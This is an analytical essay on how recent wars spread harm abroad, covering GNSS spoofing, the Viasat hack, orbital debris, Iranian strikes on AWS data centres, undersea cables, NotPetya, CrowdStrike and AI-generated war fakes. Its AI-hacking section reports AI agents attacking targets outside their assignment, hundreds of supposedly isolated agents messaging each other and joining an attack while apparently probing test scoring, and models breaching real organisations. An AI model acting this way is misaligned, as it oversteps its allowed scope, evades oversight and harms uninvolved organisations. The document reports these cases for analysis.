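False positions can mislead people far outside the transmitter's range. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March ships near the Emirati coast falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards Hormuz. Energy traders use ship tracks to estimate how much oil is on its way, and Kpler had to filter out false crossings. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* warns that compliance software can mistake a false track for a real port call. A bank might then refuse to finance a cargo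 because the ship appeared to have visited Iran.

Better equipment would help. Humphreys says that ships' receivers are perhaps 15 years out of date, and that some use only one GPS frequency while a phone can use four satellite systems. But a captain who relies on a tablet the insurer has not approved may lose the insurance payout after a collision. Researchers can also navigate using signals from mobile phone masts. In a Mojave Desert test, they drove a vehicle for nearly 5 kilometres under GPS jamming with an error of a couple of metres. Masts are little use in mid-ocean, though ground-based jammers cannot reach far out to sea either.

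### Clocks that run on satellite time

Many systems on land use the signals only to set their clocks. In most 5G networks, phones and masts take turns on the same frequency, so neighbouring masts have to agree on the time to within about 1.5 microseconds. Otherwise one mast transmits while its neighbour is receiving.

Power companies use satellite time to compare the alternating current at distant points on the grid. An error of about 30 microseconds distorts the measurement by about 1 per cent. The grid can run without this comparison, because generators and most safety switches respond to the local current, but engineers may take longer to notice a growing fault. European rules require the fastest share traders to timestamp their orders to within 100 microseconds of official time. An exchange whose clocks drifted further than that could still match buyers and sellers, but regulators could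 not reliably tell who had traded first.

If the signal disappears, a backup clock takes over and slowly drifts. It remains good enough for

time available = largest tolerable error ÷ drift per day

The table applies this to rounded drift rates for three kinds of clock. Temperature changes and ageing parts would shorten the times, especially for quartz clocks.

| Backup clock | Drift per day | Mobile network (1.5 microseconds) | Grid measurement (30 microseconds) | Trading records (100 microseconds) |
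|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good quartz | 8.6 microseconds | 4 hours | 3.5 days | 12 days |
| Rubidium | 0.86 microseconds | 42 hours | 5 weeks | 4 months |
| Caesium | 0.0086 microseconds | 6 months | Years | Years |

Mobile networks are therefore the most exposed. A phone company with quartz clocks could have trouble on the first day, though many companies also receive time by cable from a central caesium clock. Spoofing is harder to guard against than jamming because the backup takes over only if the equipment detects that the signal is false.

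China keeps a network of ground-based radio transmitters that can supply time and position without satellites. The United States switched off a similar system in 2010, and most of Europe's transmitters had closed by the end of 2015. China could therefore cope better than many countries outside the war if both sides attacked navigation signals.

According to evidence given to the parliamentary hearing, losing satellite positioning and timing would cost Britain an estimated £1.4 billion a day, about a sixth of its average daily output. The estimate is for a nationwide loss, which a few jammers could not cause. An enemy would have to disable several satellite systems or place transmitters all over Britain.

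### The attack on Viasat

Hackers can reach much further than a jammer by attacking the ground network that runs a satellite service. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. The United States and the European Union later blamed Russia. American and European officials said the aim was to stop Ukraine's government and armed forces from communicating, according to The Record.

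Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the hackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device and moved to the part of the network that operators use to manage customers' modems. From there they sent genuine management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Soon after three in the morning, a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine began making it hard for other modems to stay online. A little over an hour later, large numbers of modems across Europe started dropping out.

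The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine, which Russia was invading, and tens of thousands in the rest of Europe. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence research centre CCDCOE, records affected customers in Germany, France, Poland, the Czech Republic and Britain, among other places. Viasat had put these customers in the same section of the network as the Ukrainian ones, so the destructive commands reached both groups.

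The German manufacturer Enercon told The Stack, a technology news site, that it could no longer monitor or control 5,800 wind turbines remotely. The outage lasted for weeks. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, but faults that staff would normally have fixed from a control room could require a site visit.

Viasat found no damage to the satellite and said that a factory reset could fully restore the modems. It still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March because that was often the quickest way to reconnect people. The harm outside Ukraine was modest, since KA-SAT was a fairly small service and most Europeans had other ways to get online.

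A similar attack on Starlink could affect far more people, because Starlink has millions of customers around the world and is the only fast connection in many remote places. In July 2025 an accidental software failure at SpaceX cut off Starlink users worldwide for about two and a half hours. Engineers fixed that failure centrally, but if an attack disabled customers' equipment, repairs could take as long as they did for Viasat's customers, or longer.

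### The arithmetic of collisions

A satellite in low orbit travels at more than 7 kilometres a second, so a fragment the size of a marble can disable it. On 2 November 2026, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) listed about 15,800 working satellites and 47,360 objects that radars and telescopes regularly track. It estimates that another 1.5 million pieces measure between 1 and 10 centimetres, most of them too small to track.

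The collision rate for one satellite is

*r* = *n* × *A* × *v*

Here *n* is the number of objects per cubic kilometre, *A* is the collision cross-section and *v* is the typical speed at which two objects meet. The cross-section is the area around the satellite's centre that another object's centre must pass through for the two to collide. Each second the satellite sweeps through a tube of volume *A* × *v*, which contains *n* × *A* × *v* objects on average.

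If *N* similar satellites share a region of volume *V*, then *n* = *N*/*V*. Adding up the rates for all of them would count each collision twice, so the total is

total rate = ½ × *N* × *r* = *N*² × *A* × *v* / (2*V*)

Doubling the number of satellites therefore doubles the danger to each one and quadruples the number of collisions.

Suppose, as a simplification of the present population, that 15,000 satellites are spread evenly between 400 and 600 kilometres up, a region of about 1.2 × 10¹¹ cubic kilometres. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-section of 300 square metres, or 0.0003 square kilometres, and a speed of 10 kilometres a second. With these values, *r* is 3.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ per second, so a satellite that never steered would have a collision about every 85 years. If none of the 15,000 steered, there would be a collision about every four days.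 With 30,000 satellites, there would be about one a day.

Satellites manoeuvre to avoid collisions. Starlink's made 148,696 such manoeuvres in the six months to November 2025, one every 1.8 minutes. Thiele and colleagues used the tracked positions of satellites, old rocket stages and debris to calculate how soon the first collision would be likely if all avoidance manoeuvres stopped. The table combines their results with those in the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026). The last column is 1 − e^(−1/τ), where τ is the expected time to the first collision in days.

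| Date | Expected time to a possible collision | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. The calculation uses a cross-section of 300 square metres, which counts any two satellites that pass within about 10 metres of each other as colliding, though some would miss. With smaller cross-sections, the expected time for June 2025 rises from 5.5 days to 23. The calculation also treats orbits as random, although companies arrange their satellites to stay apart. But when Thiele and colleagues simulated the real orbits, the number of close passes was within a factor of two of the formula's result.

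In a war, hackers could stop satellites from manoeuvring by locking out their operators. War could also interrupt the data that manoeuvres depend on, making them unreliable. A solar storm in May 2024 caused a milder disruption. It made the paths of satellites in low orbit hard to predict, and nearly half of the active ones manoeuvred within three days. No major collision followed, but operators could still send commands, which they might not be able to do in a war.

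### What past tests left behind

In 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile about 860 kilometres up, leaving more than 3,000 trackable fragments, most of which are still in orbit. Thiele and colleagues find that this test and an accidental collision in 2009 account for much of the peak in debris at around 800 kilometres. Satellites from countries that had no part in either event now have to avoid the pieces.

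In a test in November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites about 480 kilometres up. The destruction produced more than 1,500 trackable fragments, and the crew of the International Space Station, including its Russian members, took shelter in their return capsules. Nearly all the fragments had fallen back and burned up within about three years. India's 2019 test, at under 300 kilometres, left far fewer fragments, and the last tracked one was gone by 2022.

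The difference is mainly due to height. Below about 600 kilometres, air drag brings most fragments down within a few years. At 800 kilometres the air is so thin that they can stay in orbit for a century. A war that destroyed Starlink satellites, most of which fly at 550 kilometres or lower, would therefore leave shorter-lived debris than one that destroyed spy satellites at 800 kilometres.

Even so, the collisions could continue after the war. Fragments could destroy other satellites and create new fragments faster than air drag removes them, a process called Kessler syndrome after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler. heise's *ESA report warns of space debris and overcrowded orbit* quotes the agency as saying that the amount of debris would keep growing even if all launches stopped. Thiele and colleagues cite research finding that the main Starlink region is also above the threshold for runaway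 growth.

But they say that such a cascade takes decades to centuries to develop. They compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which did lasting local damage without ending shipping. Operators could keep flying satellites afterwards, at a higher risk of losing them. Debris in low orbit also would not reach the navigation satellites, which fly about 20,000 kilometres up. The evidence on debris therefore does not support predictions that a war would quickly destroy every satellite service.

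### A nuclear weapon in orbit

A nuclear explosion in space could do that kind of damage to low orbits much faster. In July 1962 the United States tested a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and satellites flew through them on every orbit. Over the following months the radiation disabled about a third of the satellites in low orbit at the time, including Ariel 1, Britain's first, although Britain had no part in the test.

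In February 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which officials later described as nuclear. Russia denied this, but in April it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the 1967 treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The 2026 Doomsday Clock statement from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that both Russia and China "appear to be contemplating" placing such weapons there. The public evidence about China is much thinner than that about Russia.

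The weapon would make the most sense for a state that was losing a war and had few satellites of its own to protect. China has a space station and is building constellations of internet satellites, so it would suffer badly from using the weapon.

### What AI adds

AI gives armies more reason to use commercial satellites. Targeting software needs a constant supply of new images, and drones need satellite links to send footage to distant data centres. Private companies can supply more of both than most governments. In 2022, a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation.

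A large constellation is hard to destroy with missiles. SpaceX has roughly 10,000 Starlink satellites and can launch replacements by the dozen, so an enemy would run out of interceptors long before it had destroyed them all. That may prevent a great deal of debris. But it also makes jamming, hacking the ground network or exploding a nuclear weapon more attractive, and all three are likely to affect civilian customers too.

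Nobody could plan a manoeuvre every two minutes by hand, so operators rely on automation, which creates another dependence, on position data. According to *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024), operators get this data from GPS receivers on their satellites or from radars on the ground and share it through American authorities. They then calculate the chance that two objects will collide. Starlink moves a satellite if that chance reaches 1 in 100,000, while NASA's threshold is 1 in 10,000.

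If the American military stopped sharing satellite positions to hide its own satellites, operators in neutral countries would have less data for predicting collisions. Altered data could be worse, because software relying on it might steer a satellite into danger or fail to move it out of the way. Something similar happened by accident in 2019, when a bug in SpaceX's alert system hid a rising chance of collision with a European satellite, and the European operators had to move theirs instead.

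The software that decides when to move a satellite mostly applies a fixed threshold, which requires no advanced AI. Better AI could reduce the number of manoeuvres by predicting orbits more accurately. Its predictions would still depend on tracking data, and most countries with satellites do not have enough radars of their own to check that data.

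## Data centres, undersea cables and shared software

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Several Gulf banking apps failed that week, and one in Pakistan, which was not fighting, failed three weeks later. Most of Amazon's customers recovered by moving their data to other countries. Moving data abroad depends on undersea cables and undamaged data centres there, and it does not protect against destructive software that reaches many countries at once.

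### How a cloud service survives a fire

A company that uses the cloud rents computers in somebody else's data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which each have one or more data centres with their own power supply and network links. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are up to 100 kilometres apart, so that one earthquake, flood or power cut should not stop them all.

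A bank might keep its customers' balances in three zones. When somebody pays a bill, the database confirms the payment only after at least two zones have recorded the new balance. If one zone burns down, the others still hold correct records and take over. This works well only if the zones are close together. Light covers about 200 kilometres of glass fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip to a zone 100 kilometres away can take one millisecond. A round trip between Frankfurt and Dubai would take at least 48 milliseconds, and a single payment may involve dozens of round trips.

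Companies that keep a copy in a distant region therefore usually let it lag slightly behind. AWS's *Regional services* warns that a company switching to that copy may lose recent data, and must practise the switch to know it will work. AWS believed that most customers could be safe enough within one region.

That belief is reasonable if zones fail independently. If each zone has a probability *p* of failing in a given year, the chance that at least two of three fail is

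3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* at 1 per cent, this is 0.03 per cent, or about once in 3,400 years. But an enemy can attack several zones on the same day. If the chance of a war with such an attack is 0.5 per cent a year, the region would fail about once in 190 years, and nearly all of the risk would come from the war. These numbers are invented, but AWS's list of the shared disasters that its zones should withstand does not include war.

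### The strikes on Amazon

The first strike came at about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time. It started a fire in one of AWS's three UAE zones, and firefighters shut off the power. In messages to customers quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, AWS at first expected to restore connections within hours, but a day later it expected to need at least another day. By then a second UAE zone had failed, and a drone exploding near a site in Bahrain had disrupted a zone there. Water from the firefighting did further damage.

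The bank in the example would now have one zone left in the UAE, so its database could not get two zones to confirm a payment. The remaining zone might also not have enough computers to do the work of three. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, writes that losing two zones at once made the standard recovery plans fail.

On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Bahrain had lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. Most customers there had already moved their work abroad, as AWS had urged them to do since March (Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). More than six months after the strikes, AWS had restored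 only five computing services in each country. More than 130 were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain (Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*).

### Which services stopped

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and call centre were down for about 48 hours, but its branches, cash machines, cards and website kept working, according to ADCB (2026). First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic also had trouble with their digital services. ADCB did not give a cause, and the link to Amazon was unclear (Khan, 2026). Christian attributes the banks' outages to the strikes, and a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the outage had affected financial institutions using AWS (Gulf Daily News). The link is therefore likely for some of these banks, though nobody has confirmed it for each one.

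Other companies themselves attributed their disruptions to the AWS outage. Alaan, a payments firm, told customers that its app and website were down but their cards still worked. AutoRABIT's *AWS ME-CENTRAL-1 Region Outage (UAE)* (2026) records twelve days of disruption at a software company. Careem, an app millions of people in the UAE use for taxis and food deliveries, also went down.

SadaPay, a Pakistani payments company, is the clearest case of harm in a country outside the fighting. It ran its systems on AWS in Bahrain, and its app failed for all users on 24 March after conditions there worsened overnight (Dawn's *Sadapay says app unavailable after Amazon Web Services disrupted in Bahrain* (2026)). Drone strikes in Bahrain had stopped people in Karachi from sending money through the app, and few of them can have known that it ran on computers there. The harm was limited, because customers'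 money was safe and their debit cards still worked. The company said three days later that it had fully restored the service.

Some companies could not legally move their data. Many governments require banks, hospitals and public agencies to keep data inside the country, which protects it from foreign courts and spies but leaves it within reach of the same missiles. The UAE later let some organisations move theirs abroad. Ukraine's parliament acted sooner, changing the law a week before Russia's invasion in 2022 so that the government could store data in foreign clouds.

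### Why Iran said it attacked

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck the AWS data centres in March to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. TechRadar could not verify this claim in *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate*. The American armed forces use AWS, including to run Claude for some intelligence work, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Nobody outside the companies and armed forces involved knows whether the strikes interrupted any military work.

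Iran later gave other reasons. In the spring the Guards described an attack on Amazon's Bahrain site as punishment for assassinations (Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). In July, according to Capacity, they claimed to have destroyed the site with cruise missiles in response to an American attack on Darkhoyin, where Iran has an unfinished nuclear power station. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so another hit would have done little to its customers. The shifting reasons suggest that Iran came to target the data centres because they were American property within easy range, whatever they were running. If so, keeping military work out of a data centre would not fully protect its civilian users.

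So far the strikes have caused only limited withdrawal. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, although insurance has become much more expensive. But as of September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a huge data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi where it had agreed to be the first tenant. In October Ghalibaf, Iran's chief negotiator, threatened anyone in the region who gave land, energy or money to AI companies that Iran accuses of helping its enemies.

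Moving abroad worked in March because customers could go to data centres that were not under attack and had spare computers. In a war between the United States and China, data centres in Japan and South Korea might be in danger too, and their customers would all look for space elsewhere at once. AI work would be the hardest to move because it needs chips that are already scarce. AI data centres are also easier targets than the ones Iran hit because they are larger. They cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, and if Taiwan's factories had stopped, nobody could quickly replace the chips destroyed in an attack.

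### How undersea cables work and who repairs them

Undersea cables carry more than 95 per cent of the data that travels between continents. A typical deep-sea cable is about as thick as a garden hose and contains pairs of glass fibres. Lasers on shore send pulses of light down the fibres, and amplifiers every 50 to 100 kilometres boost the signal. When a cable breaks, operators send its traffic through other cables, and users notice only if those are too full or take a much longer route.

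To find the break, engineers send a pulse of light from the shore and time its reflection:

distance = speed of light in the fibre × time ÷ 2

If a light pulse sent down the cable reflects back after three milliseconds, the break is about 300 kilometres away. A repair ship sails there, drags a hook along the seabed to lift each broken end, joins in a new piece and lowers the cable again. The ship has to stay almost still for hours or days, which makes it an easy target. It also needs insurance and permission from whoever controls the water.

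A war that keeps repair ships away degrades a cable network even if nobody attacks it. Fishing gear and anchors cause most of the 150 to 200 cable faults that occur worldwide in a normal year. With roughly 600 cables in the world, that is about 0.3 faults per cable. At this rate, six cables would suffer about two faults within a year, and without repair ships those faults would remain unrepaired.

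This risk was real in the Gulf in 2026. In March Alcatel Submarine Networks, a French company laying the 2Africa cable, declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented the work. The ship had laid most of the cable in the Gulf but not the last five kilometres to the beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026). Iran International's *Alcatel pauses subsea cable repairs in Persian Gulf as Iran plans fees* (2026), citing the maritime data firm Windward, reports that the company had paused repairs in the Gulf by May, after Iran demanded permits and "protection fees". In the Red Sea, repair ships could not safely reach another cable, which kept running in a degraded state.

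The Strait of Hormuz carries less than 1 per cent of the world's international bandwidth, according to the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body (The National's *Fears of Middle East internet cuts over Iranian threat to undersea cables* (2026)). That figure is hard to reconcile with Windward's description of the Gulf as the main remaining data link between Europe and Asia. The danger is mainly regional. Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on cables through the strait for their internet, according to LB.ua's *Повязані з Іраном судна кружляли над підводними кабелями після погроз Тегерана* (2026), though the committee says the region also has links over land. The Red Sea matters much more to the rest of the world, because its 17 cables carry most of the data between Europe, Asia and Africa.

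### Accidents and sabotage

It is often hard to tell whether a ship broke a cable on purpose, because a crew that wants to cut one can drag an anchor and call it an accident.

| Date | Damage | What is known about intent |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Three cables in the Red Sea | Probably the anchor of a ship that its crew had abandoned after a Houthi missile hit it |
| November 2024 | Two cables in the Baltic | A Chinese ship dragged its anchor nearby; Swedish investigators could not establish whether it did so deliberately |
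| December 2024 | A power cable and four data cables in the Gulf of Finland | A Finnish court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the tanker's officers |
| February 2025 | A cable between Taiwan and its Penghu islands | A Taiwanese court jailed the Chinese captain for deliberate damage |
| September 2025 | Several cables in the Red Sea | Probably an accident |
| December 2025 | Two cables between Finland and Estonia | A Finnish court jailed the Russian captain and an Azerbaijani crew member for sabotage |

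Location affected how long the damage lasted. In November 2024, a repair ship fixed one of the Baltic cables within about ten days, while repairs in the Red Sea that year took months, partly because rival authorities in Yemen both claimed the right to authorise them.

In October 2026, after new Iranian threats, Windward saw three sanctioned tankers and an Iranian fishing boat linger over cables in the Gulf of Oman. According to LB.ua, Windward thinks the vessels might have been mapping the cables or placing explosives, but ship tracks alone cannot confirm either.

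A war around Taiwan could disrupt internet access in other countries, as an earthquake off the island's southern coast did in December 2006. The earthquake broke nine undersea cables and slowed or cut connections in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and elsewhere. Even in peacetime, eleven repair ships needed 49 days to finish the work. Companies have since laid many more cables in the region, so one disaster would now cut a smaller share of the traffic. But countries also depend on the internet far more than they did then, and a war could keep repair ships away until it ended.

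### How NotPetya got out of Ukraine

Software also carries harm to other countries. Companies everywhere use the same programs and let the makers update them automatically, because a computer without the latest security fixes is easy to attack. Anyone who takes control of a maker's update system can therefore reach all of its customers. Malicious code can also spread through the internal networks of multinational companies.

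NotPetya used all of these routes. On 27 June 2017 hackers sent it out through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by itself, using passwords it found on infected machines and a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March, but many companies had not installed the update. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to restore victims' files.

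NotPetya hit banks, hospitals, airports, power companies and government offices in Ukraine, as well as foreign companies that did business there. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, Maersk, the Danish shipping group, had M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian accounting software that spread the malware, on a single computer in Odesa. Within hours, staff at its port terminals could not tell which containers were on which ships, and lorries queued outside in several countries. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It rebuilt a crucial part of its network from one surviving copy in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

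NotPetya cost the American drug maker Merck about $870 million, FedEx's European business about $400 million and Maersk up to $300 million. It even reached Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. The White House roughly estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion but published no calculation. *Pirates without Borders* (2023), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, found that the attack also reduced profits at the victims' customers, bringing the total loss to four times the victims' own. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most.

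Insurers refused to pay Merck because its policies excluded war. An American appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, reasoning that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a company far from any fighting. Lloyd's had already told its insurers to exclude large state-backed cyberattacks explicitly, so future victims may bear more of the cost themselves.

### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file to help its software recognise new attacks. The file made the software look for a 21st value when there were only 20. Because the software runs in the most protected part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again at every restart.

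CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included machines that airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters relied on. Staff had to repair many of them one at a time. The American airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

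CrowdStrike was trying to help its customers, and the file destroyed no data. An attacker with the same access could have erased the disks. Chinese companies mostly escaped because few of them used CrowdStrike, so a belligerent might be able to attack through software that third countries use but its own country does not.

### What AI adds to hacking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. One simulation has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May it reported that AI's ability to carry out long cyber tasks was growing faster than before, and that a newer version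 of Mythos had completed a second simulation, based on an industrial control system.

These test networks were easier to attack than a well-defended real network. Nobody was monitoring them or trying to remove the intruder, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are better evidence of what a model could do to a small company with weak security than to a major bank.

According to The Next Web, the institute reported in September that, in a more recent test, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older OpenAI model. The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so the public version should be less dangerous.

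AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, have also broken into real organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three real organisations during badly configured tests. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

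These cases show that an AI agent can harm an organisation that no human chose as a target, but not how often this would happen in a war. The companies had made mistakes in setting up the tests, and the damage was tiny compared with NotPetya's. A military would have reasons to control its agents more tightly, since a stray attack could expose its methods or bring another country into the war. But it might release them in a hurry, with safeguards removed and no reliable connection for stopping them.

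### Why the cyberwar in Ukraine mostly stayed there

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine did not bring another NotPetya, as many officials and security companies had warned it would. Russian hackers used several new data-destroying programs in the first weeks, but outside Ukraine these turned up on only a few machines, in Latvia and Lithuania. The attack on Viasat's satellite modems was the main exception.

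One explanation is that Russia held back. Microsoft, which helped defend Ukraine, wrote in June 2022 that Russia had been careful to confine its destructive software to particular Ukrainian networks. Russia had reason to avoid drawing NATO into the war, and NotPetya had already hit Russian companies.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that such attacks are hard to carry out because hackers can rarely combine speed, intensity and control. An attack that does great damage without getting out of hand takes months or years to prepare, so a general who needs to disable a power station by tomorrow will use a missile instead. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that Russia could not keep up the pace of its cyberattacks after the first weeks of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which fits this account.

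Ukraine also defended itself well, with years of practice, help from foreign companies and governments, and copies of important data abroad. Even so, in December 2023 hackers crippled Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers. Russia could still do serious damage inside Ukraine, so Russian weakness is a poor explanation for the lack of spillover.

AI's effect depends on which explanation matters most. If Russia held back by choice, better tools would make little difference to a government that wanted to spare bystanders. If Russia was limited by speed and skill, AI could remove much of that limit by preparing many attacks at once. The United States and China would also have reasons to spare neutral countries whose support they wanted. But so many countries use American software that a Chinese attack on it would be harder to contain than an attack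 through a Ukrainian tax program.

AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Defenders then have to install each fix on every machine, because an attacker can get in through a single machine that was missed. NotPetya's victims had gone three months without installing a fix that already existed, so better flaw-finding would not have saved them. Faster automatic updates would shorten such delays but make a faulty or malicious update more dangerous.

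Software makers can reduce that danger by sending each update to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had first tried its file on 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers it disabled, about 85,000 would have crashed. But the other 99 per cent would have waited longer for protection, and an attacker could write code that stays inactive until the trial is over. Large cloud companies have the resources to manage this trade-off and are likely to gain most from AI-aided defence. A hospital in a poor country, with old software and no security staff, will probably become easier to attack.

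## Trust in images, identities and certificates

During a war, people in other countries have to decide whether a video shows a real attack, whether a caller is really the finance director, and whether a website belongs to their bank. News agencies and fact-checkers vouch for content, while passport offices, employers and phone companies vouch for identity. Companies called certificate issuers vouch for technical credentials, the digital proofs that one computer checks on another. AI has made content and identities much easier to fake. It cannot forge a properly made credential, but a government or an issuer can withdraw one.

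### Fabricated war footage

India and Pakistan fought for about four days in May 2025. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) examined 437 posts about the conflict on the social network X. Only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction that other users write and vote on. An AI-generated picture of a stadium in ruins drew 9.6 million views without a note. Old or unrelated footage was still the most common tactic. Indian television channels also falsely reported a coup in Pakistan.

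The next month Israel and Iran fought for twelve days. The three most viewed fake videos in BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* together drew over 100 million views. EDMO's *Monthly brief no. 49* (2025) counts 1,502 articles by European fact-checkers that June. Of these, 14 per cent were about this war and 10 per cent were about Ukraine.

In the first two weeks of the 2026 Iran war, the New York Times identified over 110 AI-generated images and videos, according to The Decoder. Copeland, of BBC Verify, estimated that such material was viewed hundreds of millions of times. A researcher at Brookings, an American think tank, found that 7 to 8 per cent of Community Notes mentioned AI, up from 1.5 per cent around the 2024 US election. Some of those notes presumably label genuine pictures as fake, so the figure reflects suspicion as well as actual fakery.

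Some of the fakes concerned countries outside the war or reached people there. WTOP News' *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026) describes an AI-generated video of a burning tower in Bahrain, which accounts associated with the Iranian government shared. It also describes a warning, falsely attributed to Israeli intelligence, that told Israelis in Germany and the United States to be careful in public or stay indoors. Der Spiegel and other German publications printed AI-generated images that had come through an Iranian agency network, even though Der Spiegel's professional picture editors were better equipped to spot fakes than most people who saw them.

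Corrections did not keep up with the fakes. 404 Media reported that X announced in March it would temporarily stop paying accounts that posted AI-generated war footage without a label. A researcher quoted in Daily Sabah's *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy* said his feeds were still full of such footage, and one fake drew more views than the announcement. In October people were still sharing a compilation of supposed American strikes on Iran that mixed fake clips with real ones from Lebanon and Gaza, according to Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026).

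### Real evidence that people take for fake

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, most of them children. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic.

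The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this effect the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone can dismiss genuine evidence as one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability. In a simple version, suppose people see *U* genuine recordings and *F* fakes, none with any proof of origin, and cannot tell them apart. The chance that a given recording is fake is then

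liar's dividend = *F* ÷ (*U* + *F*)

If 90 genuine recordings and 10 fakes are circulating, the chance that any given recording is fake is 10 per cent. With 60 fakes and the same 90 genuine recordings, it is 40 per cent, and a general who claims that a genuine video is fake sounds four times as plausible. The effect depends on how many fakes people believe there are, so a warning about deepfakes can also make false denials more believable.

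*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that an accused commander gains something in court by claiming that a recording is fake, whether or not the judges agree. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, an investigator at Human Rights Watch said that fakes had slowed his team down but had not changed how it works. For a foreign government deciding whether to impose sanctions or take in refugees, a delay of weeks may matter as much as a wrong answer.

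In the best experiments on false denials, published in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back support when people had read about the scandal, but did little when they had watched it on video. The researchers finished collecting data in 2022, before convincing AI-generated video was common, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

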